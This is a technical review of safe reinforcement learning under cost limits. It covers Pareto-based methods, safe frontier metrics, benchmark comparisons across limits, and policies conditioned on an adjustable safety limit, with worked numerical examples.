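| C-MORL | Yes, if β allows a large enough step |
| IPRO | Yes, if the oracle can search among single routes |

### The car that never moves

At each update, gradient-based Pareto methods search for a policy change that improves both return and safety, without using weights or limits. They stop when no such change exists, at which point the policy is undominated, at least among similar policies.

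An undominated policy can still be useless. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that never moves. No policy is safer, so any change that earns more reward also adds risk, and training stops. It can stop just as easily at a very fast car that crashes. On the five routes, training could stop at A or D, and nothing in the method would then move it to C.

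The usual update also tends to favour one objective. It takes the shortest possible weighted average of the two gradients. Suppose the gradient of return is (1, 0) and the gradient of safety is (0, 3). The shortest average is (0.9, 0.3), which gives return a weight of 0.9. Both objectives then improve at the same rate, 0.9 per unit step, although safety could improve three times as fast as return.

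Zhou and colleagues make two corrections. First, they divide each gradient by its squared length before averaging. In the example, the update becomes (0.1, 0.3), and safety improves nine times as fast as return. They reason that a longer gradient usually means an objective is further from its optimum. But measuring cost in different units would also change its gradient's length, and so the balance between the objectives.

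The second correction lets training leave an undominated policy that breaks the limit. It caps the weight on return, and lowers the cap when cost isn't falling fast enough. If the two gradients each have length 1 and point in opposite directions, they cancel out when weighted equally, and training stops. Capping the weight on return at 0.3 leaves a net push of 0.4 towards safety, so training gives up some return to reduce cost.

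In six Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, the uncorrected method met the limit on only two, with returns of 1.99 and 0.80. The corrected method, GCPO, met it on all six and had higher returns on those two, 6.44 and 2.39. Without the cap, GCPO exceeded the limit on every task, so the cap appears to be essential. When the limit was 50, however, TRPO-Lagrangian beat GCPO on one task, with a return of 6.13 compared with 4.15. GCPO trains for one limit at a time, so finding a frontier still requires training it again at each limit.

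### The safe Pareto frontier

A robot may have several goals besides safety, such as fast delivery and low energy use. A policy is on the safe Pareto frontier if it stays within the cost limits and no other policy within those limits dominates it on these goals. With a single goal, the frontier contains only the policies that have the highest return among those within the limits.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that removing unsafe policies from an ordinary frontier can miss useful safe ones. Suppose policy P scores 10 for speed and 6 for energy saving, with a cost of 20, while policy Q scores 12 and 7, with a cost of 40. P isn't on the ordinary frontier because Q scores higher on both goals. If the cost limit is 25, removing Q leaves nothing, even though P is safe. Counting cost as a third objective would keep P, but the algorithm would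 then have to search a larger frontier.

Gu and colleagues look for safe undominated policies with an algorithm that switches between two kinds of update. When every cost is approximately within its limit, the algorithm improves performance on the goals together. Otherwise, it reduces one of the costs that exceed their limits. The agent can therefore break the limits during training.

Li and colleagues claim the first sample-efficient methods that keep every policy within the limits throughout training, with high probability. Their algorithm CSTRL assumes finitely many states and actions, and a known policy that is safely within every limit. It uses optimistic estimates of reward, which encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of cost. At the start of each episode, it tosses a weighted coin to choose between a new candidate and the known safe policy. If U is the pessimistic cost of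 the candidate, γ the cost of the safe policy and d the limit, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

ψ = (U − d) / (U − γ)

or zero if U is within the limit. With d = 25, γ = 0 and U = 50, ψ is 0.5. The average over the coin toss meets the limit, but an episode that follows the candidate may still have an expected cost of up to 50. This has the same drawback as any other mixture when the cost measures danger to people.

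Each run of CSTRL finds a policy for one preference. It measures how far each goal falls short of its best safe value and focuses on reducing the largest weighted shortfall. Li and colleagues prove that varying the weights covers the entire safe frontier if policies can randomise. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores once and can then calculate a safe policy for any preference without further trials.

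This safety slows learning. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit d of 25 and a known safe policy whose cost γ is 0, the agent uses the safe policy 97.5% of the time at first. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many. Part of the error bound is proportional to 1/(d − γ)², so that part would be 25 times larger if the safe policy had a cost of 20. Without a known safe policy, the agent has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a fixed limit on total violation.

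### Hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity

Hypervolume measures the region that a set of policies dominates, down to a chosen reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. With a reference cost of 60 and a reference return of 0, the single routes score

10 × 2 + 10 × 5 + 30 × 12 + 10 × 15 = 580

Each product is the width of a range of cost limits times the best return available in that range. With mixtures, the steps become sloping lines and the score rises to 140 + 405 + 150 = 695.

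Expected utility is the average score a user gets from picking the best policy in the set, over many possible preferences. For the routes, the average could be taken over weights on cost that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. It is the sum of the squared distances between neighbours on each objective, divided by the number of gaps. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better.

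| Set of routes | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 580 | 4.65 | 389 |
| A, C, D | 550 | 4.65 | 704.5 |
| C, D | 510 | 2.15 | 909 |
| A, B | 270 | 2.45 | 109 |

Removing B doesn't change expected utility, because no user whose preferences are a weighted sum would pick B. It also reduces hypervolume by only 5%, although B more than doubles the best single-route return for limits from 10 up to 20. Röpke and colleagues address the first problem by including users whose preferences aren't weighted sums. They also report the largest loss any simulated user suffers from missing policies, so a gap that matters to a few users doesn't disappear in an average.

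Sparsity is the least reliable of the three on its own. It ranks the set of A and B above the complete frontier because the gap between two similar policies is small. Liu and colleagues observed this on the four-legged robot task, where a method called CAPQL had about a ninth of C-MORL's sparsity but only about a third of its hypervolume, because it covered a small part of the frontier.

### Scoring the limits that matter

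The set {C, D} has a hypervolume of 510, compared with 270 for {A, B}. But if the limit is 10, neither C nor D is feasible, while B is feasible with a return of 5. A set with a higher hypervolume is therefore not necessarily more useful to a particular designer.

Hypervolume treats every cost limit from 0 to 60 as equally likely. Dividing it by the reference cost gives the average best return over those limits, using the reference return where no policy is feasible. This average is 8.5 for C and D and 4.5 for A and B. Neither C nor D is feasible at the strictest third of the limits, but their high returns at looser limits make up for it.

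Röpke and colleagues warn that the reference point can distort the score. On the routes, A and B come out ahead of C and D if the reference cost is below 30 or the reference return is below −12. A reference return that low would make sense if having no acceptable policy had serious consequences, for example because the robot had to stop work. Röpke and colleagues use the worst value of each objective as the reference, which for the routes is a cost of 50 and a return of 2. A and D then add nothing to the score, so a designer could discard the safest route without changing the hypervolume.

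A more useful score would cover only the limits that the designer might choose. For limits from l to u, it is

average return = (1 / (u − l)) × ∫ R_S(d) dd, from d = l to d = u

where R_S(d) is the best return in the set S at limit d, or 0 if no policy is feasible. For limits from 10 to 25, A and B average 5, while C and D average 4. For limits from 20 to 50, the averages are 5 and 12. The share of limits with a feasible policy belongs beside this average, because a high return at one limit doesn't help a designer who needs another. Between 10 and 25, this share is 100% for A and B but only a third for C and D.

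## Do measured frontiers change which algorithm looks best?

Most benchmarks rank algorithms at a single cost limit, often 25, although an algorithm that trains good policies for one limit may do badly at another. Spoor and colleagues measured the trade-off frontier between return and cost on eight standard tasks, then compared three ways of setting the penalty weight at two cost limits per task. The best method differed between the two limits on six of the eight tasks. But much of this difference may come from noisy training and from policies missing their cost limits, rather than from the shape of the frontier.

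### Eight measured frontiers

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four of them, a simple robot called Point moves in circles, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the others, a simulated walking robot earns reward for moving forward quickly and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed weights on cost, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and over ten runs, then drew a smoothed curve through the results. They also trained policies for two cost limits per task (10 and 25 for the Point tasks, 25 and 400 for the walking tasks), using the gradient rule, PID control, and a fixed weight selected from the 25. The study took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

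The curves have three main shapes:

- **PointCircle:** Return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20, then flattens. The five-route frontier with mixtures bends at the same cost.
- **PointButton:** Each extra unit of allowed cost adds about the same return over the whole range.
- **Hopper:** The curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again.

The frontier's slope shows how restrictive a limit is, and it can vary widely from one limit to another. On the five routes, lowering the limit from 25 to 20 reduces the best return by 4%, while lowering it from 20 to 15 reduces it by 21%.

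Slopes are harder to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues describe the walking tasks as more restrictive because their curves are generally steeper, but they also attribute the steepness to differences in scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make the slope 100 times steeper without changing the choice between policies. The percentage of return lost is a better basis for comparison.

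### The best method at each limit

The table shows the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost is within the limit, followed by that return. The last column lists the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

| Task | Stricter limit | Looser limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | Fixed weight, 43.42 | PID, 46.10 | 20, 150 |
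| PointGoal | Gradient, 6.62 | None | 15, 40 |
| PointButton | Gradient, 0.47 | PID, 5.41 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush | Gradient, 0.59 | PID, 5.49 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | Gradient, 1683 | PID, 1713 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | Gradient, 3128 | Gradient, 3400 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | PID, 2965 | Fixed weight, 4089 | 5, 400 |
| Ant | PID, 3332 | Gradient, 2727 | 5, 400 |

On PointGoal with a limit of 10, PID control earned more than three times the gradient rule's return, but its cost was far over the limit, so the feasibility-first rule excludes it. At a limit of 25, all three methods had measured costs over the limit, at 25.48 for the fixed weight, 25.52 for the gradient rule and 30.84 for PID control. The fixed weight's excess is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6, so its true average cost may well have been within the limit.

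On PointCircle, every method met both cost limits. At a limit of 10, the fixed weight had the highest return, but its lead was only about half a standard error. At 25, PID control had the highest return, about two standard errors above the fixed weight. The weight selected for the limit of 25 produced a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.16, so that policy also meets the limit of 10, with a higher return than any of the three methods tested at that limit.

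Spoor and colleagues conclude that how restrictive a limit is influences which method performs best. Their results are compatible with this but don't show it. Seven tasks have a winner at each of the two limits, and the winner changed on six of them. If the winner were picked at random from the three methods at each limit, it would change on two-thirds of tasks on average, and on at least six of the seven about a quarter of the time.

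The results for Ant also can't reflect the true frontier, because the best measured return fell from 3332 to 2727 when the limit rose from 25 to 400, and a looser limit can't lower the best achievable return. A designer with a limit of 400 would do better to use the policies that PID control trained with a limit of 25.

### On the frontier but in the wrong place

A method can do badly because its policies are inefficient, or because they are efficient but miss the requested limit. PID control did badly on PointGoal mostly because it missed the limit. The policy it trained for a limit of 10 had a cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34, close to the fixed-weight policy for a limit of 25, which had a cost of 25.48 and a return of 23.80. Spoor and colleagues likewise find that policies that missed their limit were still close to the measured frontier.

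Raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased PID control's cost by only 3.4, so the controller barely responded to the limit. It may have adjusted λ too slowly. Both of its active gains were 0.0001, while the gradient rule's step size was 0.035, or 350 times as large. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, it changes 1,750 times in a run. A cost that stayed 17 above the limit would then raise λ by 0.0017 each time, taking it from 1 to about 4 over the whole run. The fixed weight selected for this limit was 4.67.

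Spoor and colleagues tested only this one PID setting, which they describe as the most common in practice, and they acknowledge that a broader search would reveal more. Other researchers have used much larger gains, such as the 0.1 and 0.01 in *Saute RL*. The choice of gains can determine whether a method meets its limit. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PID control's proportional gain from 10 to 1 on a goal-reaching task with a limit of 25, and its cost rose from 25.1 to 28.3. On a robot arm task, the same change raised the return from 67.9 to 81.2 and the cost from 24.2 to 25.4. These figures are rough because each setting had only three runs, but they suggest that PID control's wins and losses in the table depend as much on its gains as on the limits.

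### Why does Hopper get steep twice?

If policies can be mixed, the true frontier is concave, so its slope never increases as the cost limit rises. The slope of Hopper's measured curve increases at a cost of about 300, so that curve can't be the true frontier.

On Hopper, a mixture of policies would give a higher return than the gradient rule achieved at the same cost. The gradient rule's policies had a return of 1682.52 at a cost of 24.54 when trained for a limit of 25, and 1682.93 at a cost of 357.75 when trained for a limit of 400. The fixed weight selected for the limit of 400 gave a return of 1979.64 at a cost of 428.91. Using the fixed-weight policies in 82% of episodes and the gradient rule's policies for the limit of 25 in the rest would give a return of about 1927 at a cost of 357.75. That is about 244 more than the gradient rule's return at that cost, although the difference is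 only about one and a half standard errors.

The dent may have appeared because PPO failed to find the best policies at intermediate costs. It may also come from smoothing, since the curve is a smoothed average of very different runs. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing may explain small stretches on Hopper and PointPush where return falls as cost rises.

The third possibility is that a fixed weight in this study isn't a fixed price on cost. At every update, the algorithm rescales the gradient of cost to the same length as the gradient of return, a technique from Stooke and colleagues. The update direction is then

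(1 − u)∇J_r − uβ∇J_c, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_r‖/‖∇J_c‖.

The effective penalty per unit of cost is λβ. With λ = 1, the penalty is 50 if the gradients have lengths of 100 and 2, but it falls to 2 if the second length grows to 50. The penalty can therefore change during training and differ between runs with the same λ.

With exact gradients, this rescaling gives the two parts of the update lengths in the ratio 1 to λ, so they can cancel only at λ = 1. At any other weight, training would continue towards the highest return or the lowest cost. The measured policies do change gradually with λ, probably because noisy gradient estimates, averaging and a finite training time smooth out the switch at λ = 1. Even so, the rescaling means the usual geometry of weighted sums doesn't strictly apply to the sweep.

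If mixtures of policies are acceptable, a designer can correct for dents in the measured frontier by drawing straight lines between the best measured policies and ignoring everything below those lines. Otherwise, a dent may be a real feature of the frontier. Sweeping through fixed weights is a poor way to explore it, since that would never find B in the five-route example.

### One learner's frontier

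All eight curves show what PPO achieved, which may be well below what is possible. Spoor and colleagues ran a preliminary test on PointCircle with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, using 15 weights and five runs per weight. SAC's frontier had a different shape, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. A limit that looks restrictive for one algorithm may therefore be less restrictive for another.

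Averages also hide large differences between runs. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the winning fixed weight had an average cost of 283.79 and a standard deviation of 427.59. Seven runs with costs near 5 and three near 930 would produce roughly these figures. The method would then meet the limit on average, but a designer who trained only one policy would have a 30% chance of getting one whose cost was more than twice the limit. The curve would show the average as a point even though no run had produced a policy near it.

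On Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed weight had an average return of −2602, with a standard deviation of 6697, while PID control had a return of 3332 within the same limit. A steep drop in return at the strict end of a measured frontier can therefore result from failed training rather than a real tradeoff between safety and reward.

Spoor and colleagues argue that a single point on the frontier isn't enough to judge an algorithm, and they ask benchmark designers to publish measured frontiers with their tasks. Their recommended limits include at least one from a steep part of each curve and one from a flatter part. This seems sensible, because testing at only one of them could miss an algorithm's weakness at the other. But they compared the three methods at only five of the 17 recommended limits, so their results don't show how the methods rank at the other 12.

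### Other tests at several settings

If one algorithm's frontier is above another's everywhere, the ranking doesn't depend on the limit. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, make a claim of this kind for a method that makes policy updates more cautious. SHAPO works in three steps:

1. It shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes the policy worse.
2. It calculates the gradient at this worse policy.
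3. It uses that gradient to update the original policy.

This gives more weight to rare harmful actions and less to rare beneficial ones. In a simplified example with a bell-shaped distribution of actions and a shift of 0.1, SHAPO's response to an action three standard deviations from the mean is about 30% stronger than usual if the action is harmful and 24% weaker if it is beneficial. At the setting that most often worked best in the experiments, the shift is about 0.014 and both changes are about 4%.

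Mani and colleagues compared PID control with and without SHAPO from several starting values of λ. In their Safety Gym experiments, they used a limit of 10, five runs and 10 million steps. They report that SHAPO improved the trade-off at every starting value.

However, these curves differ from those of Spoor and colleagues. The limit is the same at every point, and the controller keeps changing λ, so the starting value mainly affects how cautious the agent is early in training. The curves also measure safety by the cost rate during training, which is weak evidence about the final policies available at other limits. Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's two extra settings but left the original algorithms' settings unchanged, which may account for some of the improvement.

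Two benchmarks varied the limit, but only for PPO-Lagrangian, so they can't show whether rankings change. *CRAX* (Tomilin and colleagues) tested limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit reduced return by much more than loosening it raised return, as expected if the frontier is concave. On the five routes with mixtures, for example, moving from 25 to 15 loses 3 units of return, while moving from 25 to 35 gains only 1. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tried one stricter and one looser limit on each of six video-game tasks. Stricter limits lowered return, and on some tasks the change in return was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

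*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several algorithms at two limits, 20 and 40, for agents that learn from recorded data. At 20, the paper's own algorithm, PLS, was the only one to meet the limit on every task, and it had the highest return on most of them.

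## Can one policy serve many safety levels?

A delivery robot may need a stricter cost limit at busy times of day than at quiet ones. Its designer could train a separate policy for each limit, but each policy would need its own training run. A limit-conditioned policy takes both the limit d and the current state as inputs, so an operator can change d after training. Several methods now produce policies that stay close to most of the limits in their training range. These policies are less reliable outside that range and at very strict limits, and the scores that researchers usually report can hide these failures.

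For the five routes, a perfect limit-conditioned policy is a lookup table that gives the best route for every limit. A neural network has to learn this table from examples. If it trains only at limits of 10 and 25, the examples don't show where between them to switch from B to C. If it switched at 15 instead of 20, the expected cost at a limit of 15 would be 5 over the limit.

### A walking robot with adjustable speed

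Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at whatever speed an operator requests while using as little power as possible. They set a minimum for the reward (forward speed) and minimised the cost (the motors' power use plus a penalty when the legs hit the body). The same theory applies when the cost is limited and the reward is maximised.

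The algorithm feeds the requested speed z to the policy, the critic and the multiplier. During training, it draws z at random between 0 and 0.5 metres per second. For each z, it looks for the policy that maximises, and the multiplier that minimises, the average of

Q_λ(s, a, z) = λ(s, z) (Q_r(s, a, z) − V(z)) − Q_c(s, a, z), where λ(s, z) ≥ 0.

Q_r and Q_c are the critic's predictions of discounted future reward and cost. V(z) = z/(1 − γ) is the discounted total for a robot that walks steadily at speed z. With γ = 0.99 and z = 0.5, V(z) is 50. If the critic predicts a total of 45 and λ is 2, the shortfall of 5 gives a penalty of 10. For a limit on cost, the equivalent quantity would be Q_r(s, a, d) − λ(s, d)(Q_c(s, a, d) − d), with d on the same discounted scale.

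The multiplier needs the target as an input because its right value depends on the limit, as in the example of the five routes. Fixed weights on power did badly in the experiment for much the same reason. One of them gave a speed of 0.51 when the target was 0.5, but 0.31 when the target was 0.1. The multiplier also depends on the state, so that the robot keeps up its speed throughout the episode instead of alternating between too fast and too slow.

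The table compares one policy for all targets with separate policies, each trained for a single target. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| Target speed (m/s) | Actual speed, one policy | Power penalty, one policy (W) | Power penalty, separate policies (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 142 | 127 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 175 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 188 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 253 | 133 |
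| 0.5 | 0.55 | 361 | 143 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 774 | – |

The single policy stayed within 0.05 metres per second of every target in its training range. But at 0.5 metres per second, it had about 2.5 times the power penalty of the policy trained only for that speed. Bohez and colleagues explain that different speeds call for different ways of walking, while their single policy mostly changes the length of its stride. At 0.6, slightly outside the training range, the robot fell short of the target and its penalty more than doubled, because the longer strides made its legs collide. A designer who needs only two or three speeds would probably do better to train a separate policy for each.

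This robot receives the same target throughout an episode, so its input doesn't show how much of a safety budget it has used. *Saute RL* adds the remaining budget to the state. With a limit of 25, an agent that has taken 10 unsafe steps sees a budget of 15 and can become more careful as the budget runs down.

### Limits that training never covered

Bohez and colleagues could sample targets from the whole range. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yao, Liu and colleagues collect data at only a few limits and try to train a policy that also works at the others. Their algorithm, CCPO, has two modules.

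Versatile value estimation predicts future reward and cost at limits for which there is no data. It splits each prediction into a part that depends on the state and action and a part that depends on the limit:

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

For example, suppose ψ is (2, 10) for some action and z(d) is (1, d/20). The predicted cost is then 12 at a limit of 20 and 22 at a limit of 40. At a limit of 30, the formula gives 17 without any data from that limit.

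This works if z changes smoothly with the limit. Yao and colleagues assume a polynomial can approximate z, and prove that the prediction error shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training limits grows. On the five routes without mixtures, the best return jumps from 5 to 12 at a limit of 20. A simple polynomial fitted at a few limits could easily miss a jump like that.

Conditioned variational inference then adjusts the policy. For each limit d, the algorithm solves a small convex problem to find a price on cost, λ_d, and a temperature, η_d, that controls how sharply the policy may change. It uses them to calculate an improved distribution over actions:

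q(a | s, d) ∝ π(a | s, d) exp((Q_r(s, a | d) − λ_d Q_c(s, a | d)) / η_d)

Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 20, and a safer action has 8 and 10. With λ_d = 0.1, their scores (reward minus λ_d times cost) are 8 and 7. If η_d is 1, the algorithm multiplies the ratio of the riskier action's probability to the safer one's by 2.7. A stricter limit might raise λ_d to 0.3. The scores are then 4 and 5, and the algorithm divides that ratio by 2.7 instead. Finally, the algorithm trains one network to imitate these improved distributions at many limits at once.

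In the experiments, simulated robots ran between two boundaries or moved in circles. The algorithms collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, and Yao and colleagues tested them at 13 limits from 10 to 70. One comparison method was a Lagrangian version of SAC that received the limit as an extra input. Another combined the outputs of two TRPO-Lagrangian policies, each trained for one of the two nearest limits. For a limit of 30, it gave equal weight to the policies for 20 and 40. For a limit of 10, it extrapolated, taking 1.5 times the output of the policy for 20 and subtracting half the output of the policy for 40.

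The table shows the average excess over the limit at limits that were not in the training data.

| Task | CCPO | SAC with the limit as input | Blended TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO was much safer than the other two methods on four of the five tasks. On Ant-Run the blended policies were safer, though their average return was about 8% lower. The result for SAC suggests that three training limits are too few if the network receives the limit as an ordinary input. The blended method's excess of 60 on Drone-Run shows that a blend of two acceptable actions can be dangerous. When Yao and colleagues trained the blended method at six limits instead of three, its average excess across four tasks fell only from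 16.7 to 12.5, compared with 0.69 for CCPO trained at three.

Both of CCPO's modules seem to matter. On Drone-Circle, its excess over the limit, averaged across all 13 limits, rose from 0.32 to 8.67 without the value module and to 2.36 without the policy module. But these averages don't show which limits the policy broke. The two strictest limits tested, 10 and 15, are below the training range, and the error bound doesn't cover them.

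### Asking for a return and a cost

Sometimes an agent can't learn by trial and error. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of the Singapore Strait, which is too crowded to let a learning agent experiment with ships. Ships there do produce a great deal of tracking data, and offline methods can learn from recorded episodes like these. A single dataset often contains both careful and reckless episodes, so it is well suited to training a policy with an adjustable safety limit.

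In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on recorded episodes. For each step, their model, CDT, learns to predict the action from recent states and actions and from the reward and cost still to come. After training, the operator sets a target return and a target cost, which are reduced after each step by the reward and cost received. If the targets are 80 and 10, and the next step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, they become 78 and 9. The model then predicts the action that would have led to those remaining totals in the data.

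The return and cost targets can conflict. For example, an operator might ask for a return of 12 at a cost of 10, which none of the five routes provides. Route C matches the requested return and route B matches the requested cost, so the model could imitate either. If it imitates C, the cost is twice the limit.

Liu and colleagues add artificial examples to teach the model to prioritize the cost target over the return. For an impossible request, they find the recorded episode with the highest return among those within the cost target, and add a copy to the dataset with the impossible request as its label. Here, the algorithm would copy an episode of route B and add 7 to its remaining return at every step, so that the label starts at 12 instead of 5. The model learns to take route B when asked for a return of 12 at a cost of 10.

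On five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT trained without the artificial examples averaged 1.54 times the limit and exceeded it on every task. With them, it averaged 0.72 times the limit and stayed within it on every task. An ordinary decision transformer with a target cost as an extra input averaged 4.42 times the limit. A policy that only imitated safe episodes was safer than CDT, at 0.39 times the limit, but its return was lower, 71 compared with 83 on a scale where 100 is the best return in the data.

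Copying the best episode is risky in a random environment. Route C has an expected cost of 20, but one lucky episode might have had a cost of 5. The model would then learn to take C whenever somebody asks for a cost of 5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To reduce it, they choose among several episodes near the best one and filter out isolated episodes with an unusually good combination of return and cost. Both remedies should help when lucky episodes are rare, but in a highly random task many of the best-looking episodes may be lucky.

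### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL is a public collection of recorded data for offline safe reinforcement learning. Its 38 tasks come from three groups of simulations: Safety Gym, Bullet Safety Gym (simpler robots that run or circle) and MetaDrive (driving in traffic). Researchers usually report two scores:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / d

R and C are the policy's average return and cost, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. A normalised cost above 1 means the policy exceeded the cost limit. A normalised return of 0 means its average return was equal to that of the worst episode in the dataset.

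The standard protocol tests each method at three limits and averages the scores, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gym, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two groups. Methods that can't change their limit train a separate policy for each one.

Averaging over the limits is a weakness in a test of adjustable policies. If the limits average 30, a policy that ignores them and always has a cost of 30 will have about the same average cost as one that follows each limit closely.

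| Requested limit | Cost of the policy that ignores the limit | Cost of the policy that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 18 |
| 40 | 30 | 38 |
| 80 | 30 | 75 |
| Average normalised cost | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Both policies count as safe, and the one that ignores its input has the lower normalised cost, even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50% and leaves most of the loosest one unused. With these three limits, any policy with a constant cost below about 34 would count as safe.

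### Requests that the data rarely contain

Bai and colleagues argue that a model like CDT is likely to miss its targets when few recorded episodes match them. They prove a bound on the mismatch proportional to

ε (1/α + 2) H²

where H is the length of an episode, ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest share of recorded behaviour, from any starting state, that produces the requested return and cost. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and ε is one in a million. If 10% of the recorded behaviour matches the request, the expression equals 12. If only 1% matches, it equals 102. High returns at low cost are often rare in the data, although they are what an operator would most like to request.

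As printed, the cost inequality only limits how far the realised cost can fall below the requested cost. A similar argument may limit how far it can rise above the requested cost, which is what matters for safety.

Their algorithm, RCDT, adds three things to CDT:

- It gives more weight to recorded episodes with high returns and less to those above a reference cost.
- It favours actions for which a critic predicts a high future reward.
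- It penalises predicted cost, with a multiplier that rises when the predicted cost is above a reference level.

The designer fixes the reference levels for each dataset before training, which could pull the policy towards one level of caution whatever limit an operator later requests. Scores averaged over limits wouldn't reveal this effect.

RCDT had a higher average return and a lower average cost than CDT in all three groups of tasks. The gap was widest in MetaDrive, where RCDT's return was 0.69 and CDT's was 0.40. RCDT exceeded the cost limit on five of the 34 tasks, and CDT on eleven. Two of RCDT's worst results were on tasks where a car drives in circles, with normalised costs of 2.14 and 2.46. Its average cost in Safety Gym was still 0.95 because low costs on other tasks offset the violations. The main results leave out the button-pressing tasks, which are some of the hardest in DSRL.

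### Keeping a budget when luck intervenes

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, again uses a remaining budget. It rules out actions based on that budget, whereas CDT uses its cost target as one of two totals to match.

The algorithm first ignores reward and learns Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. If the remaining budget is δ, the agent may only take actions with Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ. The algorithm then trains a policy to maximize reward using only those actions. This avoids the adjustable multiplier and its oscillations, because the set of permitted actions doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

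Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs works if the environment has no randomness, but otherwise it can let the average cost exceed the limit. Suppose an action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to a good state, where the lowest possible future cost is 0, or a bad state, where it is 20. The action's expected future cost is at least 10, so an agent with a budget of 12 may take it. If the agent then uses its whole budget of 12 in the good state, the average cost is at least 16, because the cost in the bad state is at least 20.

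BCRL instead sets the next budget to

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ

where V_C(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state s′. If we ignore discounting, the new budget is 20 + 2 = 22 in the bad state and 0 + 2 = 2 in the good one, and their average is 12. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that takes only permitted actions meets the original limit on expected cost, provided that some policy can meet it.

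The rule is stricter than the CMDP. The spare 2 units are the same in both states, so the agent can't save them for the state where they would add more return. It also can't offset a high-cost choice with a low-cost one. If the five routes are single choices and the limit is 10, the agent can never take C. It takes B for a return of 5, although a mixture of A and C would return 7.

To make the policy work at any budget, the algorithm attaches a random budget to every recorded step it trains on. This budget is always at least Q_C(s, a), so each example shows an action the budget permits. In a small grid world, BCRL stayed within the limit and earned slightly less reward than the exact solution. The gap closed as the randomness decreased.

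The theorem assumes exact values of Q_C and V_C, but the algorithm estimates them from data. The algorithm also relies on the tendency of offline training to stay close to the actions in the data, rather than strictly blocking forbidden actions. Brahmanage and Kumar report that they needed no extra penalty in practice, but without a hard filter the theorem doesn't fully apply to their trained policies.

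### High returns or low costs

The comparison by Brahmanage and Kumar covers four other methods that can change their limit after training: CDT, constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), the constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC) and LSPC. CCAC and LSPC both begin by training a generative model on the recorded data. Each cell shows the normalised return followed by the normalised cost.

| Method | PointButton1 | Safety Gym, 21 tasks | Bullet, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
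|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.53, 1.68 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.04, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.68, 4.31 | 0.41, 3.18 | 0.54, 1.07 | −0.06, 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.09, 0.69 | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.60, 1.01 | 0.74, 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.07, 0.79 | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |

On PointButton1, in which a simple robot presses buttons while avoiding hazards, no method was both safe and useful. CCAC had the highest return but over four times the permitted cost. CAPS, LSPC and BCRL met the limit on average, with returns of 0.09 or less. LSPC ranks best of the five under the feasibility-first rule, although a robot with that policy would accomplish very little of the task. These results don't show whether safety on this task requires such low returns or the recorded data contain too few examples of safe button-pressing.

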